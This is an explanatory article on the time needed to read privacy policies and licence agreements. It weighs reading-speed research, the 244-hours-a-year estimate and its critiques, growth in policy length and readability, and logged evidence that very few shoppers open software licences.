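# How long privacy policies and terms of service take to read, and how much of them people read

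## What people are asked to read and how reading is measured

A privacy policy is a company's statement of what personal data it collects and what it does with that data. Terms of service are the contract that governs use of an online service, and an end-user licence agreement (EULA, or licence agreement) is the contract that governs use of a piece of software. Anyone who opens an account or installs a program encounters at least one of these documents, usually as a link near a button that says "I agree" or "Join". Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how long the documents would take to read and how much of them people read. They have found that people spend much less time on the documents than reading them would take, which matters because companies and regulators treat clicking the button as agreement to the text.

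In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the privacy policies of 75 of the most popular websites of the mid-2000s. The shortest policy was 144 words, the longest was 7,669 (about fifteen pages), and the median was 2,514.

Most sites use a clickwrap, a button or box that records a user's agreement to a document without requiring them to open it. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) describe the common layout, which has an inviting button in plain view and smaller links to the policies above or below it. They argue that this layout hurries people into the service, past the point where they might object.

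### Notice and consent

Regulators call the underlying approach notice and consent. Firms disclose their practices in a privacy policy, and users agree or decline. The approach grew out of the Fair Information Practice Principles, which several governments drew up in the 1970s when people worried about credit databases on mainframe computers. The version adopted by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has five principles: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement.

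In the late 1990s the FTC judged that the Internet was changing too quickly for new legislation and left privacy largely to industry self-regulation, though Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998. As McDonald and Cranor recount, no general rule required firms to post a policy or governed a policy's length, format or readability, but the FTC could pursue a firm for deception if it broke the promises in a policy it had posted. The agency also surveyed hundreds of commercial sites each year and counted how many had policies. The count rose every year, so by that measure the approach was working, but it didn't show whether anyone read the policies.

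Economists argue that privacy policies can correct an imbalance of information. A visitor who hands over an email address cannot tell whether the firm will sell it, but the firm knows. Used-car buyers have the same problem, and will not pay full price for a good car because it might be a bad one. A published policy should close the gap by letting customers compare policies as they compare prices and leave firms with bad ones, so that firms start to compete on privacy. This argument depends on people reading the policies. McDonald and Cranor object that reading takes time, and that a sensible person will skip a policy if they expect the benefit to be worth less than that time. They add that customers can compare policies only where they have alternatives, as they do among booksellers but not with Wikipedia.

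How much time, then, does reading cost? That depends on how fast people read.

### Reading rate

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps and take in words only during the pauses between them, called fixations. A fixation lasts about a fifth to a quarter of a second, and in that time the eye sees seven or eight letters clearly. The reading researcher Mark Seidenberg used these figures to calculate a rough upper limit on reading speed. Four fixations a second at seven letters each make 1,680 letters a minute. Dividing by six, for a five-letter word and the space after it, gives 280 words a minute.

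Most calculations about privacy policies assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which McDonald and Cranor took from the psychologist Ronald Carver as typical of people with a high-school education. Textbooks often give 300. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, traced the 300 figure partly to a much-reprinted table of ten readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then pooled 190 studies, published between 1901 and 2019, in which 18,573 healthy adults read ordinary text silently for understanding or pleasure. The average was 238 words a minute, which he treats as the figure for non-fiction, and he puts most adults between 175 and 300. On this evidence, 250 is slightly high.

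For a privacy policy it is probably more generous than that. The participants in Brysbaert's studies were mostly university students; when one team tested both students and a sample from the wider community, the students read at 248 words a minute and the others at 218. People over about 60 read more slowly, as do people reading in a second language. Difficulty matters more still. In an experiment of 1978, readers managed 262 words a minute on easy passages and 182 on difficult ones. Brysbaert offers a correction based on word length, since hard texts tend to have long words:

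expected rate = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

English non-fiction averages 4.6 letters a word. His own article averages 5.1, for which the formula gives 215 words a minute. For the hardest passages of the 1978 experiment, which average 5.4, it predicts 203, still faster than readers achieved. People may well read legal prose full of defined terms more slowly than its word length suggests.

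Laboratory readers also know that somebody is timing them. Brysbaert cites a comparison in which students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes when they read it at home and timed themselves. Both groups understood it about equally well, so interruptions and wandering attention seem to account for the extra time.

A policy of 2,500 words, close to the median in McDonald and Cranor's sample, takes this long to read once from start to finish:

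| Words a minute | Where the rate comes from | Time for 2,500 words |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | Slow end of Brysbaert's range for non-fiction | 14 min 17 s |
| 238 | Brysbaert's average | 10 min 30 s |
| 250 | The usual convention | 10 min |
| 300 | Fast end of Brysbaert's range | 8 min 20 s |

The choice of reading rate changes the estimated reading time by a factor of 1.7, which matters when a researcher multiplies that time by hundreds of websites. But even at 300 words a minute, someone who had the document open for half a minute could have read only 150 words, or 6 per cent of the text.

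### Reading, skimming and searching

Carver thought people had a separate reading speed for each purpose: 138 words a minute for memorising, 200 for learning, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning, which meant looking for particular words. Brysbaert found little support for so many distinct speeds, but the evidence does favour a real difference between reading for meaning and scanning. When people scan, their eyes make longer jumps and shorter pauses, and the pauses depend much less on how common the words are, as if they were checking the shapes of words and ignoring their meaning. Skimming, which here means moving through a text faster than the ordinary reading rate and leaving parts unread, may be a mixture of the two: people scan until something looks interesting, read a little, and scan again. Brysbaert offers this as a guess that still needs testing. If it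 is right, skimmers understand only the clauses they stop to read.

Commercial speed-reading courses promise faster reading without a loss of accuracy. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter, Masson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and concluded that readers trade accuracy for speed. Careful study is much slower than ordinary reading. Students in a 1931 experiment went through 2,500-word psychology texts at 122 words a minute, or about twenty minutes a text, when asked to be as careful as they could. Someone about to sign an agreement with consequences might reasonably want to read at that speed.

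McDonald and Cranor measured how long people take to find specific information in a privacy policy, which they call "skimming". They recruited 212 people online and excluded 44 whose times suggested distraction or error. Each participant saw one of six policies, between 928 and 6,329 words long, and answered five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the site used cookies. The median time for a policy was between 18 and 26 minutes, well over what it would take to read a typical policy once. The first question, a warm-up, asked for the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. The medians for that question alone ranged from four to eight minutes and averaged 6.3. Reading a medium-length policy takes ten minutes, so searching for one fact saves over a third of the time, though few people have a specific question in mind when they sign up.

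### What each measure can show

Researchers have measured the reading of privacy policies and terms of service in several ways, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from comparing different kinds of measurements.

The simplest way to measure reading time is to calculate it without observing any readers. A researcher divides the length of a document by a reading rate and multiplies the result by the number of documents a person encounters in a year. McDonald and Cranor's often-quoted 244 hours a year is an estimate of this kind. These calculations estimate how much time people would need if they read everything that notice and consent expects them to read. They don't measure how much people actually read, and any errors in the document length, reading rate or number of documents carry over into the result.

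Logs record behaviour, such as whether people open a document and how long it stays open. The access rate is the share of people who open it at all. A low access rate is good evidence that few people read a policy there, since they would have had to open it, but opening a policy is little evidence of reading it. Time on page, which is how long the document stayed open, is more informative, but it is an upper limit on reading time because a person may leave the window open and do something else. A few such people can raise the average a lot, so the median usually describes the typical visitor better. McDonald and Cranor mention participants in online studies who take five hours over a 20-minute task.

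An eye-tracker, a camera that follows the gaze, shows which parts of the page people looked at. Researchers usually report the number of fixations, or pauses of the eye, and the dwell time, the total time the eye spends on an area. These measures can identify a reader who scrolls to the bottom without stopping, but they cannot establish whether a reader took in the words. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, the investigators stopped people after a sentence and asked what they had been thinking about. With difficult texts, readers reported unrelated thoughts 42 per cent of the time, and they did worse on questions about the sentences during which their minds had wandered.

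Comprehension questions test understanding directly, but they change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People who expect a quiz read differently, and those who have the text at hand search it for the answers, as McDonald and Cranor's participants did. People can also get multiple-choice questions right by luck or general knowledge; most could guess that a website uses cookies.

Other researchers hide an absurd or rewarding term in the document and see who notices. This method requires no quiz, and participants need not know that the study is about reading. Anyone who claims the reward or complains about the absurdity has seen the clause. People who say nothing are harder to classify, because they may never have reached the clause, or they may have noticed it, taken it for a joke and carried on. Researchers can also mistake a skimmer who happens to land on the clause for a careful reader.

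Finally, researchers can ask people whether they read these documents. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a literature review for the British government, notes that self-reported reading rates range from 1 per cent to 65 per cent across surveys. Such a wide range reflects differences in the questions and respondents as much as differences in reading. Self-reports are also easily mixed up with other measures. In one large online experiment described in the review, 9.4 per cent of participants opened the terms and conditions of a mock shop when opening them was optional. When the site displayed the full text by default, 77.9 per cent said they had at least scanned it. The first figure comes from logged clicks and the second from self-reports, so the difference between them overstates the effect of the design.

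Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch collected both self-reported and measured reading times in one survey of 500 Americans aged 50 and over. The participants said that when they joined Facebook and Instagram they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies. They reported about 15 minutes for those of Twitter and YouTube, and 12 to 13 minutes for terms of service. The survey also invited them to join a social network that the researchers had invented, and software timed how long they kept its documents open. The 112 people who opened the privacy policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it, with a median of 24. All 500 had to pass through the terms of service, where they spent an average of 81 seconds, with a median of 32. The privacy policy had 7,727 words and would have taken between 26 and 44 minutes to read.

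The comparison between claimed and logged reading times is imperfect. Participants had to recall sign-ups that were sometimes years old, and they may have cared less about an unknown site in a paid survey than about the site where they keep their family photographs. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that some participants described reading as something one "should" do, a belief that could inflate their answers. Still, the claimed times are roughly nine to fourteen times the logged averages, and lower stakes would need to have a very large effect to explain that gap. Where self-reports and logs disagree about how much people read, the logs are more trustworthy, though even they set only an upper limit.

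## The estimate of 244 hours a year

*Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) recounts how McDonald and Cranor's estimate began. Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Lorrie Cranor what would happen if everybody read all the privacy policies on all the websites they visit. Cranor told her not to be ridiculous, since that would never happen, but then began to wonder why. The two set out to calculate how long all that reading would take.

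### How the model works

For the whole United States, they calculated the annual reading time as

time to read = p × R × n

where p is the number of Internet users, R is the time it takes to read one policy, and n is the number of different websites an average user visits in a year. Leaving out p gives the time for one person. The model assumes that this person reads each site's policy once a year, on the first visit.

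To find R, McDonald and Cranor started with the median policy length of 2,514 words for 75 popular sites, chosen from a list of the sites people clicked on most in AOL's search results in October 2005. For a short policy they used 2,071 words, the average length of the policies below the median, and for a long one 3,112 words, the average of those above it. They call these two figures quartiles, though a quartile normally marks off the shortest or longest quarter of a group. At 250 words a minute, the short, median and long policies take about 8, 10 and 12 minutes to read.

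McDonald and Cranor knew of no study that measured how many sites people visit in a year, so they estimated that number, n, from monthly figures. Nielsen Online, a firm that measures Internet audiences, reported that in March 2008 the average American user visited 66 different sites from work and 119 from home. McDonald and Cranor worked out that 14 sites appeared in both counts. That left 52 sites visited only at work and 105 visited only at home, for a total of 171. They assumed that people first encountered half of the 14 shared sites at work and half at home, so the reader in their model encounters 59 policies a month at work and 112 at home.

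Multiplying these numbers by 12 would count the same sites again and again, because people return to their favourites. Nielsen's weekly counts offered a correction. The average user visited 25 different sites a week at work. Four weeks without any repeats would have made 100 sites, but the monthly count was 66, so the scale factor for work is 0.66. At home, people visited 40 sites a week and 119 a month, which gives 119 ÷ 160, or 0.74. The annual figures are then:

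work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 = 467 sites

home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 = 995 sites

Together they make 1,462 sites a year. McDonald and Cranor applied the factor of 0.66 to every site for a low estimate and 0.74 for a high one.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sites a year | 1,354 | 1,462 | 1,518 |
| Minutes to read one policy | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| **Hours a year to read** | **181** | **244** | **304** |
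| Minutes to skim one policy | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| **Hours a year to skim** | **81** | **154** | **293** |

The middle estimate of 244 hours a year is 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. The average taxpayer spent 26.4 hours on federal income tax in 2000. At 244 hours each, the 221 million Americans who were online would spend a total of 53.8 billion hours a year.

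The range from 181 to 304 hours is too narrow because it assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute throughout. The low end combines short policies with a low site count, and the high end combines long policies with a high one. With the middle values for everything else, Brysbaert's range of reading speeds would give 350 hours at 175 words a minute and 204 hours at 300.

### What the hours are worth

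McDonald and Cranor also estimated the cost of the time spent reading. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, to cover the employer's overheads as well as the wage. Studies of what people will pay to save time suggest that they value an hour of leisure at about a quarter of their take-home pay. The average wage in March 2008 was $17.93 an hour, so McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of reading at $35.86 at work and $4.48 at home.

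In a year, the reader in the model spends about 78 hours on policies at work, worth $2,791, and 166 hours at home, worth $743. The total is $3,534 a person, or $781 billion for the country, with a range of $560 billion to $1.1 trillion. Online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion in 2007. McDonald and Cranor concluded that the time people are expected to spend reading policies under the FTC's approach is worth far more than the online advertising industry, though they concede that advertising revenue understates the sales that advertising brings in.

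The $781 billion estimate is much less secure than the 244 hours because it depends heavily on who reads during office hours. Reading at work accounts for less than a third of the time but 79 per cent of the cost, and the calculation gives all 221 million users the same hours at work, including children, pensioners and people without jobs. McDonald and Cranor acknowledge that the work rate may not suit people who work fixed hours or are outside the workforce. If everyone read only in their leisure time, the same 244 hours would cost about $241 billion. That is still more than eleven times the advertising revenue, so their comparison holds.

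In a small pilot study, some participants believed that the only serious risk they ran online was losing up to $50 through a stolen credit card. For someone who believes this, reading policies isn't worthwhile, even on the lowest estimate of its cost. McDonald and Cranor inferred that such people probably don't understand the risks to their privacy, and that more people might read policies if reading took less time.

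### What the skimming experiment adds

The estimate of hours spent skimming comes from the online experiment in which participants took a median of 18 to 26 minutes to answer five questions about one policy. The medians were 23 to 24 minutes for three policies of close to 2,500 words, which should take ten minutes to read in full.

The time participants took didn't rise in proportion to a policy's length. The shortest policy, at 928 words, should take under four minutes to read, but the median time was at least 18 minutes. The longest, at 6,329 words, should take about 25 minutes, and the median was at most 26. Participants therefore seem to have spent much of their time searching for answers and rereading, whatever the policy's length.

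For the annual estimate, McDonald and Cranor used only the time for the warm-up question about the company's street address, not these totals. In an earlier study, 93 people had answered similar questions about the same 928-word policy. The researchers discarded the time for the first question as training, which left only six minutes. In the new experiment, participants typically spent a third to a half of their time on the first question, and McDonald and Cranor concluded that discarding it had made the earlier figure much too low.

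Using a single question was reasonable, because the total time depends on how many questions the researcher asks, and a sixth question would have made "skimming" slower still. People who read policies regularly would also get faster at finding things. But the 154 hours is therefore the time needed to find one simple fact, such as a street address, in each of 1,462 policies. Participants said they looked at policies to learn about other things, namely data security, the sale of their information, spam and ways to opt out.

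If McDonald and Cranor had used the time for all five questions, the annual figure would have been between about 440 and 630 hours. This suggests that 244 hours is enough to read through every policy once, but that understanding the policies well enough to answer basic questions could take about twice as long. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the times include reading the questions and choosing answers, as well as any distractions too short for the researchers to remove the result as an outlier. Still, it is the only part of the paper that tests understanding, and it gives a reason to think that 250 words a minute is optimistic.

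### Where the estimate is weak

The estimate seems to assume too many websites for the average user. Nielsen reported that in March 2008 people visited an average of 66 different sites at work, 119 at home and 105 overall. McDonald and Cranor explain that the overall average is lower than the sum of the other two because people visit some sites in both places. But someone who visits 119 sites at home cannot have visited only 105 altogether, so the averages must describe different groups, perhaps because many users were online in only one of the two places. The model treats 105 as the number of sites people visit only at home and adds the 66 visited at work. The total of 171 is 63 per cent above Nielsen's overall average. A person who uses the web heavily at home and at the office might well visit that many sites a month, but 105 seems a better figure for the average user. With the same scale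 factors, it gives about 900 sites and 150 hours a year.

The step from a month to a year is also uncertain. The scale factor describes how often people revisit sites over four weeks, and the model applies the same rate to twelve months. Revisits should become more common over time, as fewer unfamiliar sites are left to visit. Nielsen's monthly site counts were 2.6 to 3 times its weekly ones. If every further fourfold increase in time multiplied the count by the same amount, the reader in the model would visit about 1,130 different sites a year and need about 190 hours to read their policies.

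McDonald and Cranor checked their estimate of 1,462 sites a year against a study of 25 people, who visited an average of 390 different sites over an average of 105 days. The estimate works out to about 420 sites in 105 days, which is fairly close. However, the participants were acquaintances of the researchers and probably used the web more than most people, and McDonald and Cranor drew no firm conclusion from the study.

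The policy lengths come from the 75 most popular sites, but the model applies them to all 1,462. Wagner's *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) repeated the calculation with 2008 policies from 996 sites, keeping the reading speed and the total of 1,462 sites, and got 190 hours. She attributes the difference to the choice of sites. Total reading time also depends on the mean policy length, because a few very long policies add a lot of reading that the median doesn't reflect. McDonald and Cranor describe 2,514 words as the mean in one place and the median in another, so it isn't clear which they used.

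The estimate assumes that people read each policy once a year, which can overstate or understate the time needed. Someone who read a policy last year need not read it again if it hasn't changed. But Wagner found that between 2005 and 2017 about a fifth of sites altered at least one sentence of their policy each month. At that rate the average policy changes more than twice a year, and few people could find the altered sentence without rereading the whole policy.

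McDonald and Cranor note that sites belonging to one company may share a policy, which reduces the reading. However, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) found in *Privacy Policies over Time* that 20.3 per cent of websites had a policy that linked to at least one other privacy policy, most often one of Google's. A person who wanted all the details would have to read the linked policies too, though Google's only once. Even then they might not learn what happens to their data. An earlier measurement had found web beacons, tiny invisible images that track visitors, on 94.6 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8 per cent of the policies from 2019 mentioned them. Amos and colleagues suggest that some sites may leave the explanation to the tracking company's own policy.

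The estimate's largest omission is people's purpose in reading. Notice and consent requires people to compare firms, so someone buying a book would have to read several booksellers' policies first. McDonald and Cranor suggest that comparison might roughly double the reading time. But someone who cares only about credit-card theft could skip the policy of any site that doesn't ask for a card number.

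### 201 hours, 444 hours and 76 working days

People also attribute several other figures to McDonald and Cranor. One comes from the discussion in their own paper, which puts the reading time at "approximately 201 hours a year, worth about $3,534". The $3,534 is the value of 244 hours, so the 201 is almost certainly left over from an earlier draft.

MediaPost covered that draft, reporting that reading would take between 16 and 444 hours a year, that most Americans would need about 200, and that the national cost would be $365 billion. Simple assumptions reproduce both ends of the range. Someone who visits the same 119 sites all year and reads short policies needs 16 hours. Someone who visits 66 sites at work and 119 at home, all of them new every month, and reads long policies needs 444 hours. The published abstract still mentions a "lower bound of 119 sites", which makes sense only if people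 visit the same sites all year. McDonald and Cranor used the scale factors to replace these extremes with a much narrower range.

The claim that reading privacy policies would take 76 working days a year is harder to explain. It appears in Time's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies*, which quotes an article by Alexis Madrigal in *The Atlantic*. Madrigal wrote that each user would spend 25 days a year reading policies, or 76 days at eight hours a day, and that the national total was 53.8 billion hours. These figures are inconsistent. The national total is 243 hours for each of 221 million people, or about 30 eight-hour days, but 76 such days would be 608 hours.

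Dividing 608 hours by 1,462 policies gives 25 minutes a policy, close to the median time participants took to answer all five questions about a policy of ordinary length. Most likely, the 76 days came from the experiment's question-answering times, while the national total came from the ten-minute reading time. If so, the 76 days is an estimate for a different activity, which McDonald and Cranor chose not to estimate.

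Other outlets reported the paper accurately. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) gave about 250 hours, or 30 full working days, and ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* gave 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. *Read the Label*, from Cranor's own university, Carnegie Mellon, goes further than the paper. It states that a person who read every policy "would spend more hours reading than most people spend online each year". The paper compares 40 minutes of reading a day with 72 minutes online. The statement would be true if each policy took 25 minutes to read, because the reading would take 100 minutes a day.

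### How much longer policies have become

Researchers still quote the 2008 figures as if they were current, although policies have grown much longer since then. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of software that analyses policies, states that a user "will have to spend at least 181 hours per year" on them.

Amos and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to assemble just over a million English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019. The median policy grew by 74 per cent, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and policies got longer on both popular and less popular sites. One in twenty policies had fewer than 248 words, and one in twenty had more than 3,404.

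Wagner's collection is smaller, with 56,416 different texts, but it runs from 1996 to 2021 and covers mostly popular sites. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. At 250 words a minute, the 2021 average takes 17 minutes to read. Reading the policies of 1,462 sites would take more than 400 hours a year, or over an hour a day.

Policies are growing in both collections, but their average lengths differ. Wagner's average for March 2019 is 3,599 words, and she gives the average in Amos and colleagues' data as 2,178. She offers two reasons for the gap. Less popular sites, which tend to have shorter policies, make up more of Amos and colleagues' larger collection. She also retrieved complete texts by following links from short summaries to the full policy. How researchers define and extract a policy can greatly affect its measured length. Wagner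 found that Microsoft's took 152 minutes to read, which implies about 38,000 words, while the Australian consumer group CHOICE counted 14,861 words in Microsoft's policy. The dates may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two counts covered different amounts of text.

New privacy laws explain some of the growth. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to disclose specific information about how they use personal data. Wagner compared policies that came to mention the GDPR with those that didn't. Between March and June 2018, the first group grew by an average of 928 words and the second by 159, which was not a statistically significant increase. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, and between December 2019 and June 2020 the policies that mentioned it grew by an average of 1,104 words while the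 others did not grow. Firms that mention a law may differ from other firms in several ways, but the timing strongly suggests that these laws, which were meant to tell people more about what happens to their data, also made policies take longer to read.

Later studies show how much the estimate depends on the kind of site. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) measured 91 online shops' policies and found an average of 1,943 words, with lengths from 19 to 11,761 words. Four of the pages had nothing to do with privacy, including a returns policy and a notice that the text was being updated. The shops combined 19 of the policies with unrelated documents such as terms and conditions, so visitors looking for information about their data would also have to read about refunds.

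*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found that 44 per cent of US banks published at least one privacy policy in addition to the standard notice under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. All of a bank's policies together had a median length of 769 words and a mean of 1,572, but the median for the largest banks was 4,017. Since a few large banks serve a large share of customers, a typical customer probably faces much more text than the typical bank publishes. The same is true of websites, which is a reason to measure popular ones, as McDonald and Cranor did, at least for the sites where people spend most of their time.

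### How hard policies are to read

Researchers usually measure difficulty with readability formulas, which estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. Wagner's main one is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. Plain English scores above 60, and a text that scores below 30 suits university graduates. The average privacy policy scored 37 in 2001, 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021. A policy with 27 words to a sentence and 1.75 syllables to a word scores about 31. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and only 6.7 per cent of the privacy policies from 2021 would have met that standard. Amos and colleagues used a related formula that gives an American school grade. Their median policy rose from grade 11.9 (the end of high school) in 2000 to grade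 13.2 (the first years of college) in 2019.

These scores are better for tracking a trend than for judging who can understand a text. Wagner applied two other formulas to the policies of 2021, and one put the median policy at 16.7 years of education while the other put it at 13.4. Much of the gap comes from calibration, because the designers of different formulas required test readers to answer different shares of the comprehension questions correctly. Amos and colleagues point out that the formulas don't account for a document's organisation, formatting, length or the difficulty of its ideas.

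Wagner also counted words such as "mainly" and "significant" that make a statement vaguer. In 2021, 72 per cent of sentences in privacy policies contained at least one. Such words need not slow a reader down, but they can leave the reader unsure how many partners a company shares data with.

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested more directly why legal writing is hard. Contracts had many more rare words than other kinds of English, and more passive verbs, unusual capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause sits inside another and interrupts it, as in "the data that the partner that we appointed collects include your address", so the reader has to remember the beginning of the sentence until its verb arrives. In experiments, people understood and remembered less of passages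 with these features than of passages without them, and centre-embedding did the most harm to memory.

This matters for the estimate of hours because formulas that count letters and syllables cannot detect centre-embedding. Brysbaert's correction for difficult texts relies on word length, so it would miss centre-embedding too. A person who reads and understands a privacy policy is therefore probably reading more slowly than 250 words a minute. The experiments also suggest that companies could shorten the reading time without removing any information, because much of the difficulty comes from how lawyers write sentences and comparatively little from the legal ideas.

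### Newer estimates

Consumer groups and companies have made their own calculations, mostly by dividing the word counts of a new set of policies by a conventional reading speed. CHOICE's *Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability* covered 75 policies that Australians are likely to encounter, including those of shops, banking apps and government check-in apps. The average policy had about 4,000 words and took 16 minutes to read, so all 75 would take almost 20 hours. CHOICE also calculated that the policies for a weekend in Melbourne with a flight and a show would take over three hours to read, not counting those of a hotel or a taxi app.

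Another Australian body, the Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), estimated that it would take 14 hours to read the privacy policies of every digital service a person uses in one day. CPRC presents this as part of a daily burden of up to 14.5 hours, which overstates the problem because most people use many of the same services from day to day and needn't reread their policies each time. The 14 hours are better understood as the time it would take to read all the policies for the first time.

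NordVPN, which sells privacy software, found that policies in the United States average 6,938 words, which take 29 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Nord Security's *Americans would waste a whole workweek every month* multiplies this time by the 96 websites that Americans typically visit in a month and gets 46.6 hours. The company applied policy lengths from the 20 most visited sites to all 96, and it made no deduction for sites whose policies a person had read the month before. The site count is more useful than the total. It is close to the 105 that Nielsen reported in 2008 and well below the 171 in McDonald and Cranor's model, which supports using the lower number for an average person.

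The table below updates the estimate. Its figures are calculated from the published inputs, assuming a reading speed of 238 words a minute and one reading per site per year. The column for 1,462 sites uses McDonald and Cranor's count. The column for 900 sites starts from Nielsen's overall average of 105 sites a month and applies the model's scale factors.

| Average policy length | Where the length comes from | Minutes a policy | Hours a year, 1,462 sites | Hours a year, 900 sites |
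|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,178 words | Amos and colleagues' data for March 2019, as Wagner reports it | 9.2 | 223 | 137 |
| 2,514 words | McDonald and Cranor, 75 popular sites | 10.6 | 257 | 158 |
| 4,191 words | Wagner, March 2021 | 17.6 | 429 | 264 |
| 6,938 words | NordVPN, 20 most visited sites | 29.2 | 710 | 437 |

The last row is too high in both columns, because nobody visits only sites with policies as long as those of the biggest companies. Wagner's length is reasonable for popular sites but probably too long for the many small ones that a person visits once. The figure from Amos and colleagues' data covers small sites better, but it is a few years older and may miss parts of longer policies. A range of 140 to 430 hours a year therefore seems defensible, and 244 falls within it. McDonald and Cranor's number has lasted partly because its errors have opposite effects. It counts too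 many sites for the average person, but the policies on those sites have since grown longer.

All these figures are for someone who reads at the average speed for ordinary non-fiction. At 175 words a minute, the slow end of Brysbaert's range, every entry in the table rises by about a third.

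## How few software shoppers opened the licence

Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for retail software online opened the licence agreement, according to both versions of *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen. The 2009 working paper covers 45,091 households that visited the websites of 66 software companies. The version published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2014 covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. The detailed figures below come from the 2009 version.

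### Counting shoppers

The browsing logs came from a research company that had recruited a representative panel of American households. Panel members installed a plug-in that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. Bakos and colleagues used the logs for January 2007 and limited the study to companies that offered software on their own websites and let visitors open the licence before buying. That left 56 retailers and 10 providers of free software. The researchers excluded companies that made buyers click "I agree" during checkout, so the study measures how many people opened a licence when nothing required them to acknowledge it.

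Many people visit a software company's website for reasons other than shopping, such as finding a manual or getting help with a program they already own. The researchers therefore used three increasingly strict definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who began to check out. People often return to a shop several times before they buy, so the researchers also combined each person's visits to a company over the month. They counted a licence as opened if its page stayed open for at least one second.

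| Shoppers at retail sites | Single visits | Licence opened | Visits combined by month | Licence opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least 2 pages | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) | 63,272 | 53 (0.08%) |
| Viewed at least 5 pages | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) | 40,697 | 49 (0.12%) |
| Began to check out | 5,509 | 5 (0.09%) | 3,534 | 6 (0.17%) |

The rate rises as the definition gets stricter but stays below two in 1,000. The highest figure is based on only six people, so the true rate among buyers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.4 per cent.

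The few shoppers who opened a licence spent little time on it. On single visits to retail sites, the median time was 29 seconds and the average was 48, while the average licence had 2,277 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 120 words in 29 seconds, or 5 per cent of the average licence. The six people who also began to check out had a median time of 94 seconds, enough to read about a sixth of it.

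Shoppers could also have learned about the terms from someone else, so Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular websites that sometimes discuss licences, including consumer-advice and technology news sites. Across 148,552 shopping visits, they found three people who had looked at anything about licence terms. Two had downloaded a program that analyses licences, and the third had looked at a mock licence.

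### Other counts

Researchers and journalists have found similarly low rates for privacy policies. In *Privacy Policies as Decision-Making Tools* (2004), Jensen and Potts reported logs from a website in a university setting that required registration. Only 131 of 55,158 sessions, or 0.24 per cent, included a visit to the privacy policy. They thought that commercial sites might have higher rates, but not the roughly hundred times higher needed for even a quarter of users to open a policy. A Forrester Research analyst told E-Commerce Times that fewer than 1 per cent of visitors to six major travel sites one April had read the privacy policies.

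Few Yahoo users read its privacy policy even when it was in the news. In March 2002, Internet News' *Yahoo! Widens Data Sharing Options* reported that changes to the policy could let the company share users' personal information with third parties in new ways. According to Techdirt's *Yahoo Privacy Storm Has Little Effect* (2002), the changes caused a public row that had little effect. Goldman's *The Privacy Hoax* cites a *New York Times* report that 0.3 per cent of Yahoo's users read the policy during one month that spring.

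People claimed to read much more than this. *Consumers Worry About Online Privacy, But Few Take Action* (MediaPost, 2002) reported a survey in which 40 per cent of consumers said they read privacy statements before giving a website personal information. The gap between 40 and 0.3 per cent exaggerates how much people overstate their reading, because the two figures have different denominators. Most of Yahoo's users in any month had opened their accounts earlier, and those who read the policy on joining had little reason to open it again. A count for one month or one visit therefore understates the share of people who have ever opened a policy. This problem is smaller in the software study, at least for people who began to check out, since they were about to accept a licence.

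Access rates are much higher in experiments, such as 22 per cent for the privacy policy of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's invented social network and 9.4 per cent for the mock shop's terms. Those participants knew they were in a study, which probably made them more careful. The shoppers in the logs had also agreed to be monitored, but they were choosing software for themselves, without an assigned task.

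### The informed-minority argument

Defenders of fine print argue that the few buyers who read it protect everyone else. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument in 1979, building on work by Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz about shoppers who compare prices. If a seller puts a harsh term in its contract, buyers who read the contract will go to a competitor. The seller cannot tell readers from non-readers, so it cannot offer readers a better contract and keep the harsh one for everyone else. If the lost sales cost more than the harsh term saves, the seller will remove the term for all its customers. The argument assumes that sellers compete and that readers and non-readers want the same things from a contract.

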